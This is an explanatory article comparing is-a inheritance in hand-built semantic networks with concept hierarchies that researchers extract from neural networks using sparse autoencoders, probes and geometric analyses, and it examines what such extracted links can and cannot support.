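# Inheritance failures in symbolic ontologies and in neural concept hierarchies

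## Concept hierarchies in symbolic AI and in neural networks

A concept hierarchy links general concepts (parents) to more specific ones (children). For example, animal is a parent of bird, and bird is a parent of robin and penguin. Porphyry drew such a hierarchy in the third century, in a commentary on Aristotle's categories. From the 1950s, researchers in symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, coded hierarchies by hand so that programs could draw conclusions from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, now look for hierarchies that the networks may have learned without anyone programming them in.

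### Semantic networks and inheritance

Hand-built hierarchies usually sit inside a semantic network. Sowa (1987), in *Semantic Networks*, describes this as a graph that holds knowledge in its nodes and the connections between them. A node stands for a concept or an individual, and a link stands for a relation. The link that makes a hierarchy is traditionally labelled "is-a". A small network about birds is enough to show the working parts:

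| Node | Is-a link to | Facts stored at the node |
|---|---|---|
| animal | none | breathes |
| bird | animal | has feathers; flies |
| robin | bird | has a red breast |
| penguin | bird | swims |
| Percy, one particular penguin | penguin | wears a ring on his left leg |

Suppose someone asks whether Percy has feathers. Percy's own node holds nothing on the matter, so the program follows the link to penguin, finds nothing there either, goes on to bird, and finds the answer. To learn that Percy breathes it climbs one step further. The climb works because is-a links are transitive: if a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a robin is an animal, and nobody has to draw a link from robin to animal. (The label covers more than one relation. *What is-a is and isn't*, an article in the journal *Computer*, catalogues the common interpretations, and Percy's link to penguin already differs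 in kind from penguin's link to bird.)

Builders of symbolic systems wanted inheritance because it saves work. M. Ross Quillian, whose programs did much to establish semantic networks in AI, based his case for it on human memory. In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) noted that a person asked for everything they know about machines could talk for days, and he argued that, with so much to store, a system should store a fact only where it could not infer it. Quillian (1969) built this idea into the data format of his next program, described in *The Teachable Language Comprehender*. Every concept in that program begins with a pointer to its "superset", a more generic concept, and then lists the properties that set it apart. A client is a person with the added property of employing a professional. Joe Smith points to man, man to person, and person to animal. To describe Joe Smith at eleven, the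 programmer makes a new node, points it at the existing node for Joe Smith as a boy, and adds whatever is special to that age. The new node inherits everything already recorded about the boy.

In a network with ten thousand kinds of bird, the builder records feathers once, and a newly added heron inherits them through a single link. Quillian expected a single added assertion to help his program with a great many later sentences. He based this more on the program's design than on measured results, since the program held only a small number of examples and he had not seriously tried to fill it. Inheritance also spreads errors. If somebody puts bat under bird by mistake, every kind of bat in the network inherits feathers.

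Not all early builders of concept hierarchies wanted a single tree. Quillian found the single predefined hierarchy used in some earlier programs too rigid for large amounts of material. Sowa describes a dictionary from the same period whose concepts formed a lattice, in which one concept can inherit from several parents.

### Two inferences from one link

The link from penguin to bird licenses two inferences, and they run in opposite directions.

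Membership implication means that anything that falls under a child concept also falls under its parent. Percy is a penguin, so he is also a bird and an animal. In set terms, the penguins are a subset of the birds. The inference establishes only class membership, and it does not work in reverse, since many birds are not penguins.

Property inheritance runs downward: the child has the parent's properties. Birds have feathers, so penguins have feathers, so Percy does. Sowa treats this rule as a special case of the Aristotelian syllogism, and writing it out as one shows what it needs:

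1. Every bird has feathers.
2. Every penguin is a bird.
3. Therefore every penguin has feathers.

The second premise is the membership link. The first is a separate claim about all birds, which does not follow from the link alone. If "has feathers" is replaced with "flies", the first premise becomes false. Flying is only a default, a property to assume of birds unless something more specific overrides it, and penguins are an exception. The upward inference still holds, because Percy is a bird even though he does not fly.

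So a system's success at classifying things is weak evidence that it can infer their properties, and vice versa. It might classify every penguin as a bird and still be wrong about which facts about birds apply to penguins. It might also report that penguins have feathers only because someone stored that sentence, without linking penguins to birds.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

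A neural network has no node labeled "bird". A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's state is a long list of numbers called its activations. In one 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the list has 5,120 numbers at each of 64 layers. One can picture each list as a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

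Most attempts to find concepts in that space start from the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) begins with the formulation that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If there is a direction for bird, how far a token's activations extend along it shows how strongly the concept is present. Simple linear methods detect many concepts in many models, but some representations do not fit the hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation but not a universal law.

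Even where directions exist, they are hard to find. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time doesn't clearly show which features the network represents.

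The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most widely used tool for undoing the overlap. It is a small second network with two parts. The encoder takes the activations *x* and turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f(x)*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder stores one direction per feature. It multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results, which gives *x̂*, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small:

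loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f(x)*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Without the second term, the SAE could use a little of every feature for every token, and no feature would stand for anything in particular. Many SAEs use a variant of this loss. For instance, He et al. penalise the number of active features and aim for 80 or 160 active at a time, from dictionaries of roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features.

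That formula contains neither concepts nor classes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and sometimes the best solution leaves a parent feature inactive because a child feature already supplies the parent's contribution, a failure known as absorption. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature fires and proposes a description. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the best-known case, an SAE with 34 million features that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. About 100 features were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature fired on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, but it could also fire on other bridges. A label is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, and it may be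 narrower than the range of inputs on which the feature fires.

### Probes and steering

Researchers train an SAE to find features without giving it any concepts to look for, whereas they train a probe to detect a concept they have already chosen and labelled. To build a probe for bird, a researcher collects passages that concern birds and passages that do not, records the model's activations on both, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier also does well on passages left out of its training, the activations carry information about birds. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known.

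A probe's success is limited evidence of how a network represents or uses a concept. Chalmers gives the standard objection that correlations are easy to find. Information can be present in the activations without the network using it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also points out that a classifier may separate two classes perfectly even when the concept has no single consistent direction that could be used to manipulate it.

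Steering is a more direct test of whether a network uses a representation. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a common form, in which the researcher multiplies an SAE feature's decoder direction by a chosen number, adds the result to the model's activations at one layer, and lets the model continue. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers also describes an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to find how the network encoded the state of the board, then altered its activations so that they encoded a black tile as white. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. This is considerably better evidence than the probe alone, because the change had the effects one would expect if the network were using a representation of the tile.

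He and colleagues looked for features that fired often and strongly while a model was refusing a harmful request, and found that steering with some of them could push the model towards refusing. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The experiment shows that the features affect what the model writes, but not whether they represent refusal or the wording in which refusals usually begin.

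### Why an overseer would want a hierarchy

Concept-based oversight means monitoring, auditing or correcting a model by reading or changing its internal concepts. The number of features soon becomes unmanageable. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, provides about 80,000 features for each of the 64 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, or about five million in total. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, argue that a flat list of features is not much use alone because related ideas are scattered across many features, many of the most active features track punctuation or formatting, and one sentence can activate thousands. A hierarchy would let an overseer who worries about dangerous pathogens open one branch and find anthrax and smallpox in it, or monitor the parent feature and trust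 it to cover the children. It would not solve every problem, since, as Chalmers notes, the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

### Stipulated links and discovered links

Monitoring a parent concept and trusting it to cover its children is an inference that depends on what the link between them means. The designer of a semantic network can specify that meaning, but Woods (1975) complained in *What's in a Link* that builders often had not. He imagined a node with one link to "telephone" and another to "black". The node might stand for the concept of a black telephone, or it might assert that telephones are black, in which case it is unclear whether all telephones are meant or only some. Woods held that whoever designs a notation must specify what each type of link means, so that the machine's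 procedures can treat it correctly. For example, an ontologist (someone who writes formal specifications of the concepts in a domain) can declare that a link means "every member of this class is a member of that one", and any later use of the link that breaks this rule is a mistake.

Interpretability researchers find statistical patterns in a trained network and interpret them as links, rather than defining the links themselves. Winnicki and colleagues ran a biology textbook through a model and recorded which features were active in each sentence. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of sentences in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. Strong pairs became links, and an automated step then examined the sentences behind a link and proposed a phrase for the relation. The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that bird belongs above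 penguin. Other methods produce something closer to a taxonomy. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains an SAE with parent and child features built into its structure, and reports that the parents have more general meanings while the children divide the parents' activations into special cases. Features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time.

Suppose a bird feature is active wherever a penguin feature is. This pattern is not enough to justify writing "penguin is-a bird", because it only describes which features are active on the same tokens in a body of text, and an Antarctica feature might be active almost as consistently alongside the penguin feature. At best, the pattern resembles membership implication, the rule that anything that is a penguin is also a bird. It does not involve properties of birds, such as having feathers, so it gives no evidence on whether the network applies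 what it has learned about birds to penguins.

The central question is whether links extracted from a neural network support the inferences people usually draw from links defined by hand. Answering it requires distinguishing between the extracted hierarchy, what the network represents, and how the model behaves. For example, an extracted tree may put penguin under bird even though the network does not use a bird direction when processing text about penguins. The model may still answer correctly that penguins have feathers because its training data included that sentence.

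## How concept hierarchies are extracted from neural networks

Researchers extract concept hierarchies from neural networks in several ways, and what counts as a link depends on the method. Some check whether the vectors inside a model line up with an existing taxonomy. Others train an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) and then link features that tend to fire together. Newer methods modify the SAE so that it learns parent and child features directly during training.

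### A child as its parent plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give the best-known geometric account in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They analyze the last step of a language model, when it has turned the text so far into a single context vector. The model also stores an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the context vector, and the higher the score, the more likely the model is to write that token next.

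Park and colleagues associate each concept with a set of tokens. The set for mammal, for example, includes "Dog", "cats" and "Tiger". The hierarchy begins with set inclusion, where one concept is subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's.

They then ask what a vector for animal ought to do. Adding it to the context vector should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds between a bird word and a mammal word, because a vector that favoured birds would stand for some mixture of animal and bird. From this requirement they prove that, if such vectors exist, they satisfy

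v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is at right angles to the parent's vector, so the bird vector is the animal vector plus a refinement with no animal component.

A two-dimensional example shows why the right angle matters. Let v(animal) = (3, 0), v(bird) = (3, 2) and v(mammal) = (3, −2), and suppose for simplicity that bird words and mammal words sit exactly at their concepts' points. The refinement for bird, v(bird) − v(animal), is (0, 2), and its dot product with v(animal) is zero, as required. Adding v(animal) to the context raises the score of every bird word by 3×3 + 0×2 = 9 and the score of every mammal word by the same amount, so the odds between them don't change. If v(bird) is (5, 2) instead, the refinement is (2, 2), and its dot product with v(animal) is 6. Adding v(animal) then raises the scores of bird words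 by 15 and those of mammal words by only 9. This multiplies the odds of a bird word against a mammal word by e⁶, or about 400, so a change meant to favor animals in general also favors birds over mammals.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets from general to specific. They used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They first "whitened" the token vectors, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction. The right angles do not appear without this step. They then estimated a vector for each concept, choosing a direction along which the concept's words all have nearly the same value and other words have a value near zero. Words they had held out of the estimate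 had roughly the values the theory predicts. Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent and its child's refinement was close to 0, the value for a right angle. Results were similar for the larger LLaMA-3-8B.

They also added vectors and measured the effect on token scores. Adding the vector that leads from plant to animal changed the score gap between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and the gap between mammal and reptile words by −0.06, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. This is a weaker test than the steering experiment it resembles, because at the last layer the change in a token's score is just the dot product of the added vector with the token's vector, whatever the text is. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry again, without the model writing anything.

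Park and colleagues take the links between concepts from WordNet, whose editors drew them, and test whether the model's geometry fits. When WordNet gives a child concept several parents, they use only one. The method works only at the final layer, and only for concepts whose members are single tokens, a restriction that *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tries to lift with a technique called Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

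### Random and shuffled concepts

A right angle is weak evidence in a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* supports this objection by running Park and colleagues' code on two other sets of categories, one made from emotion words and the other from random, unrelated objects. In the resulting plots, joy was perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The random categories fit the perpendicular pattern as well as the animal categories did, and even random token vectors from an untrained model produced it.

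The post blames whitening together with the number of dimensions. Whitening pushes the token vectors towards right angles with one another. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all of them exactly perpendicular, and then any invented hierarchy would pass. Take six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a alone is a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

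v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and lant is a well-behaved child of blegg. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but Park and colleagues' own rule for the length of a concept vector leads to the average, so the argument survives.) Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, so its vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02, which on a plot is hard to tell from zero.

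Park, the paper's first author, replied on the forum that the plot for joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and its difference from joy was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle. Park accepted, however, that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds several.

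One baseline gives each child a randomly chosen parent. The cosine then moves far from zero, so high dimension alone does not produce the result. Another baseline shuffles the token vectors among the words, so that the "mammal" words are still a subset of the "animal" words but their vectors are unrelated to their meanings. These shuffled concepts still pass the test. A child such as {dog, sandwich, running} is perpendicular in the required way to a parent such as {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}, for the same reason that lant is to blegg. The critics are therefore right about complete word lists, where nesting one set in another is enough to produce the right angle, so the angle is not evidence about meaning.

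The comparison that favours Park and colleagues estimates parent and child from separate samples, each containing 70% of the concept's words. This breaks the nesting, because about 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. Shuffled concepts then no longer give a cosine close to zero. For a parent with three times as many words as its child, the averaging arithmetic gives about −0.19, and Park and colleagues mention −0.2, roughly nine times what chance would produce at this width. The cosine for the real WordNet concepts stayed close to zero.

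The difference probably arises because animal words left out of the sample resemble those in it, so the sample can represent the whole set, whereas a random vector left out of a random set does not resemble the others. On this reading, the experiment shows that WordNet's categories are coherent in the model's output vectors and that their members share a common component, but not that the model reasons with a hierarchy.

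### What word co-occurrence explains

If the geometry is real, one can still ask where it comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to a simple fact about text. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in writing: "tree" turns up near "plant" more often than near "organism". For each pair of words, they compare how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The excess falls off steeply with distance in WordNet. For a small taxonomy of organisms, the fitted curve is

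f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

where *d* is the number of links between the words, so each extra link cuts the excess to about 29% of what it was.

Word2vec, an older and much simpler method than a language model, assigns each word one vector based on which words occur near it. Its vectors are closely related to the main eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, the directions along which the words differ most. Nava and Wyart could therefore work out from the curve alone what the vectors should look like.

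A seven-word example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". The fitted curve supplies the values in the table for these words. The table's first eigenvector gives all the words the same sign and varies only with their level in the tree. The next one separates the plant side from the animal side, with an eigenvalue (a measure of how widely the words spread along that direction) of about 2.7. The direction that separates bird from fish has an eigenvalue of about 1.8. The broader split has the larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it. "Plant", "flower" and "tree" all fall on the same side, while only two words contribute to the split between bird and fish. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits appear in this order, from coarse to fine, for any symmetrical binary tree in which co-occurrence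 depends only on distance and falls as distance grows.

They then sampled up to 5,000 small trees under each of many WordNet concepts and compared the actual eigenvectors with the predicted ones. The match was much better than with shuffled labels, both in word2vec and in the token vectors of Gemma 2B, with or without whitening. Finally, they applied Park and colleagues' test, including the separate 70% samples, to vectors they had built from the co-occurrence curve without a language model. Parents and refinements came out nearly perpendicular, though not exactly so even without noise. This did not happen when the parents were shuffled.

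This removes the functional argument for the right angles. Park and colleagues derived them from what a concept vector should do in a model that can adjust "animal" without disturbing "bird" and "mammal". If a falling curve produces almost the same angles, finding them in a model is not evidence that the model has any special machinery for hierarchies.

This explanation of the geometry's origin does not invalidate the measurements, however. Someone can still use the animal vector to raise the scores of animal words without favouring birds, regardless of how the vector arose. The explanation is also incomplete for language models. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". They support this with a proof for word2vec, under their assumptions. For Gemma they have only a close resemblance, because their theory does not cover how transformers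 (the type of network behind current language models) learn. They also left out words with more than one meaning. If a later stage of training put the same geometry to use, their evidence would not reveal it.

The account makes the geometry harder to interpret as a set of is-a links. The co-occurrence frequency of "bird" and "animal" is symmetric, so it does not show which is a kind of the other, and it does not depend on why a writer used the words together.

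### Links from co-activation

With SAE features there is usually no taxonomy to test against, and the researcher has to find the links. A natural rule is to put penguin under bird if the bird feature is nearly always active when the penguin feature is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, build graphs this way, following a method of Wittenmayer and colleagues. They run 500,000 captioned images through CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, record which SAE features are active on each, and draw a link from parent to child when

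P(parent active | child active) is at least 0.9

Suppose the counts for 10,000 inputs are these:

| | Bird active | Bird inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penguin active** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **Penguin inactive** | 810 | 8,990 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The probability that bird is active given penguin is 190/200 = 0.95, which meets the threshold, so penguin becomes a child of bird. The probability that penguin is active given bird is only 190/1,000 = 0.19, so bird does not become a child of penguin. The rule therefore gives the link a direction, unlike Winnicki and colleagues' overlap score, which would be 190/1,010, or 0.19, in both directions.

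Grandien and colleagues compute a weighted version, in which each input counts in proportion to how strongly the child feature fires. Suppose the penguin feature has an average strength of 2 on the 190 shared inputs and 6 on the ten where the bird feature does not fire. The weighted figure is 380/(380 + 60) = 0.86, and the link disappears. Weighting makes sense if weak activations are mostly noise, but it also lets a few strong exceptions outweigh many ordinary cases.

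Grandien and colleagues count a feature as "active" only if it is among the 64 strongest on that input. A bird feature that ranks 65th on a picture of a penguin therefore counts as absent, even if the encoder gave it a positive strength. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference. A link can thus depend on how much else is in the picture.

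Grandien and colleagues then clean up the hierarchy in several steps. They ignore features that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images, because conditional probabilities estimated from so few cases are unreliable. They drop top-level features with fewer than five descendants, and any feature whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary, since such a feature is usually active all the time and means little. Last, they delete redundant links, such as a direct link from animal to penguin when animal is above bird and bird is above penguin. For a standard SAE with 6,144 features, this left about 2,100 features and 3,000 links, mostly in two levels.

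Deleting shortcut links is harmless in a semantic network because is-a links are transitive, but links defined by a threshold may not be. Suppose the animal feature fires on 910 of the 1,000 inputs where the bird feature fires, so bird is placed under animal with a score of 0.91. The 90 inputs where animal doesn't fire could all be among the 200 penguin inputs. Animal would then be active on at most 110 of those 200, or 55%, yet the graph would still contain a path from penguin up to animal. Anyone who relied on that path to infer that animal is active on a penguin input would be wrong almost half the time. Even when both links in a path are sound, the link they imply has to be checked against the original counts.

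The main alternative is masked cosine similarity, which compares how strongly two features fire on a restricted set of inputs. The directed form uses only inputs where the candidate child is active. If the child's strengths on four such inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2) and the parent's are (1, 1, 1, 0), the cosine is 6/(4 × √3) = 0.87. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure of this kind, with a cut-off of 0.6, to trace how a broad feature in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. The example pair easily passes that cut-off but fails the 0.9 rule, because the parent is active on only three of the four inputs. Cosine similarity also ignores overall scale, so a parent that fires weakly every time scores as well as one that fires strongly every time.

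Grandien and colleagues tried both measures. Their main comparisons between SAE types held under both, though parent and child activity was less consistent in links from masked cosine similarity. Varying the 0.9 threshold changed the size of the graphs considerably, but the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. A comparison between two SAEs may therefore be fairly robust while the presence of any particular link is not, and an overseer generally cares about particular links. Even a perfect score would not guarantee a sensible pair, because features with high co-activation can be unrelated. *Tree SAE* adds a second condition to its training for this reason.

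### Hierarchy built into training

Instead of searching for parents among the features an SAE happens to learn, one can change the training so that broad features are worth keeping. Bussmann and colleagues do this with the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its features form nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the first contains 2,048 features, the next contains those and 4,096 more, and so on up to 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

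loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*₁‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*₂‖² + … + ‖*x* − *x̂*ₙ‖²

Here *x̂*₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and *x̂*ₙ the one from all the features. (A small extra term, common in SAE training, is left out.)

A toy calculation shows why this keeps parent features from being absorbed. Suppose the activations for a comma are *p* + *c*, where *p* and *c* are perpendicular unit vectors, *p* for punctuation and *c* for what is special about commas. In an ordinary SAE, a single comma feature can absorb the punctuation feature by storing *p* + *c*, so that the punctuation feature stays off. Now suppose a Matryoshka SAE has punctuation in its small dictionary and comma only in its large one. The small dictionary's error is ‖*p* + *c*‖² = 2 if punctuation stays off, because it reconstructs nothing, but only 1 if punctuation fires. The large dictionary can reach zero error either way,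 so training favours the solution in which the parent fires.

Bussmann and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, in which a child never occurs without its parent. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree and an ordinary SAE did not. On a real model, the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. With 40 features active on average, its reconstruction explained 70% of the variation in the activations, against 72% for a comparable ordinary SAE.

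A Matryoshka SAE orders features but does not link them. A feature in the first, smallest dictionary is likely to be broad, but the SAE does not connect it to particular features in the larger dictionaries, so Grandien and colleagues still had to apply the co-activation rule to get a graph. "Broad" here means that a feature removes a lot of error across many inputs, since such features help the small dictionary most. That dictionary may therefore include a feature for punctuation, which is everywhere, but omit one for a general concept that seldom appears in the training text.

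A variant by Zaigrajew and colleagues, which Grandien and colleagues include in their comparison, nests the sparsity limit instead of the dictionary. The SAE has to reconstruct each input from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on, with more weight on the smaller sets. The strongest features depend on the input, so no feature belongs permanently to a general group. The same feature might be among the strongest for one picture and a minor detail in another.

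Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, go further and write the links into the architecture. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, takes its design from Park and colleagues' geometry: corgi is dog plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A top-level SAE learns parent features. Each parent has its own small SAE for its children, with 16 or 64 of them, which works in a low-dimensional subspace reserved for that parent. For each input the H-SAE goes through these steps:

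1. The top-level encoder picks the *k* strongest parents.
2. For each of those parents, and no others, the H-SAE projects the activations into the parent's subspace.
3. The small SAE there picks one child.
4. The decoder adds up the parents' directions and the contributions of their chosen children.

Training also includes a small penalty on the error of the parents alone, so that they do not become only switches for their children. Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, produced on Wikipedia articles in several languages. One parent fired on text about marriage, including the Serbian and Hindi words for it, and its children included features for engagement and divorce.

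In an H-SAE, a child cannot be active without its parent, so P(parent active | child active) is 1 by design, even if the child has nothing to do with the parent. The figure is therefore useless as evidence of a hierarchy. A score of 0.95 in a graph built after training is more informative because it could have come out differently. When Grandien and colleagues trained H-SAEs on images, the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents. Muchane and colleagues' language examples look better, so the design may suit text more than images, but examples are weak evidence for that.

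The H-SAE design also gives every child exactly one parent and lets a parent have only one active child at a time, restrictions that a taxonomy would not normally impose. A penguin feature could not sit under both bird and swimming animals, so the H-SAE would need two copies of it. The geometry behind the design is best supported at the final layer after whitening, whereas the H-SAEs work on layer 20 without whitening. Park and colleagues' results therefore motivate the architecture more than they prove that it fits.

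Costa and colleagues use a different method, the matching-pursuit SAE, which Grandien and colleagues also tested. An ordinary SAE computes all its feature strengths in one pass. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time. It finds the feature that best fits the activations, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then looks for the best fit to what remains. This is meant to select broad features first and refinements later. It does so for the bird vector (3, 2) from the earlier example if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for animal and (0, 1) for the refinement. The first step picks animal with strength 3, which leaves (0, 2), and the second picks the refinement.

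But if the dictionary also contains a feature that points straight at bird, its fit is √13, or about 3.6, which is higher than animal's 3. Matching pursuit picks the bird feature first, which leaves nothing to explain, so animal never fires. More generally, once one feature has accounted for part of the activations, a similar feature has little left to explain. Grandien and colleagues suggest this is probably why their co-activation rule produced an empty graph for the matching-pursuit SAE on CLIP. Masked cosine similarity produced a graph, but its children were almost never more specific than its parents. These results count against reading the features as a hierarchy of co-active parents and children. They don't rule out some other structure, such as one in the order in which matching pursuit picks the features, because neither measure takes that order into account.

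Luo and colleagues (February 2026) build a feature forest by training several SAEs and learning the relations between their features at the same time. According to Grandien and colleagues' summary, they learn these relations through structural constraints and by perturbing features, and they judge the result partly by conditional co-activation. A forest is a collection of separate trees with no common root. This seems a reasonable choice for a language model, since no obvious concept includes both birds and commas.

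### What the links assert

Zhang and colleagues give a convenient common description of most of these methods. They identify a feature with the set of inputs on which it fires. One feature is then below another if its set lies inside the other's, and the 0.9 rule is the same test with some exceptions allowed. This restates membership implication in terms of activity, so that the bird feature fires wherever the penguin feature does. The result applies to actual penguins and birds only if the features are labelled correctly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a hierarchy of such sets need not match human categories. In one of their illustrations, a single feature fires on both tigers and cars. A tiger feature would be below it in the hierarchy, even though no English word names the parent category.

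None of these methods tests property inheritance. A test would need at least a representation of having feathers, in addition to those of bird and penguin, and evidence of what the network does with it when the subject is a penguin. A co-activation graph doesn't distinguish properties from categories. If a feathers feature fired on 95% of the inputs where the bird feature fires, the procedure would make feathers a parent of bird, just as it would animal. If the feathers feature didn't fire on most passages about penguins, the most likely reason would be that the passages were about ice or fish. This wouldn't show whether the network would attribute feathers to penguins if asked.

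The geometric account comes closest to giving a mechanism for inheritance. If the vectors for bird and fish both contain the vector for animal, any later computation that reads the animal component will respond to birds and fish, and a fact the network has tied to that component would apply to both. However, Park and colleagues measured their vectors at the model's output, where no later computation can use them.

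## The different relations hidden in an is-a link

A co-activation rule can put bird under feathers as easily as under animal, because the rule does not depend on what the two features stand for. People who drew hierarchies by hand made comparable mistakes, even though they knew what their nodes stood for. This was partly because English uses the same verb in "Percy is a penguin", "a penguin is a bird" and "the emperor penguin is a species", so a builder who turned each sentence into an is-a link gave different relations the same label.

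### Structural and assertional links

Woods remarked in 1975 that there was still no theory of semantic networks, although they had been around for years. He used a man's height to show what was missing. A network might store a link labelled "height" from John to "6 feet", where the far end of the link seems to name a measurement. To record "John's height is greater than 6 feet", Woods thought most people would put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the same link. But that is a condition the height has to meet, and a program that treats everything at the end of the link as a measurement will go wrong. "John's height is greater than Sue's" needs yet another arrangement, with one node for John's height, one for Sue's, and a relation between them. Builders also used the same notation for verbs, drawing a "hit" link from John to Mary, although Mary is not an attribute of John.

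Cases like these led Woods to distinguish assertional links from structural links. The "hit" link is assertional because it adds a claim about John and Mary, whose nodes already have their own meanings. A node for the event of John selling Mary a book, by contrast, would stand for nothing without its links to selling, John, Mary and the book. These links are structural because they define the node together, and none of them states a fact alone.

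The distinction also separates the two readings of Woods's black telephone node. The link to "black" is structural if it helps define a concept, and assertional if it represents a claim about telephones. A program that ignores the difference could use a node meant only for referring to black telephones to conclude that a white telephone is black.

Woods's remedy was to give each node a special link recording what the node was created to represent, and to keep facts added later separate. In one of Woods's examples, a dog bit someone and was rabid. A speaker may identify the dog by the bite and report that it was rabid, or identify it as the rabid dog and report that it bit someone. A network that stores only the two facts loses this difference.

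### Brachman's catalogue

Woods wanted builders to state what their links meant. In 1983 Ronald Brachman went through what they seemed to have meant by is-a, in *What is-a is and isn't*. Burgun and Bodenreider (2001), in *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain*, list six readings from his catalogue for a link between two classes. The bird network can illustrate them:

| Reading | Example | What follows |
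|---|---|---|
| Subset | The set of penguins lies inside the set of birds | Percy, a penguin, is in the set of birds |
| Generalization | If anything is a penguin, it is a bird | Percy is a bird, and so is any penguin yet to hatch |
| Kind-of | The penguin is a kind of bird | The same, plus the claim that penguins form a genuine kind, unlike "birds photographed on a Tuesday" |
| Conceptual containment | A chick is a young bird | Every chick is a bird by definition, so no exception is possible |
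| Role value restriction | A penguin's prey is a sea animal | Whatever Percy preys on is a sea animal; nothing follows about Percy being one |
| Set and prototype | The set of birds goes with a description of the typical bird, which flies | One may assume that Percy flies, and be wrong |

The first three readings give the same answer to whether Percy is a bird, but they differ in other cases. If the only birds on an island happen to be penguins, the island's birds are a subset of the penguins. But being a bird on that island does not make an animal a penguin, and the subset relation ends when a gull lands there. The prototype reading supports only a default assumption, which more specific information can override. English also uses "is a" for a role value restriction, which does not concern the child's own membership in the parent class.

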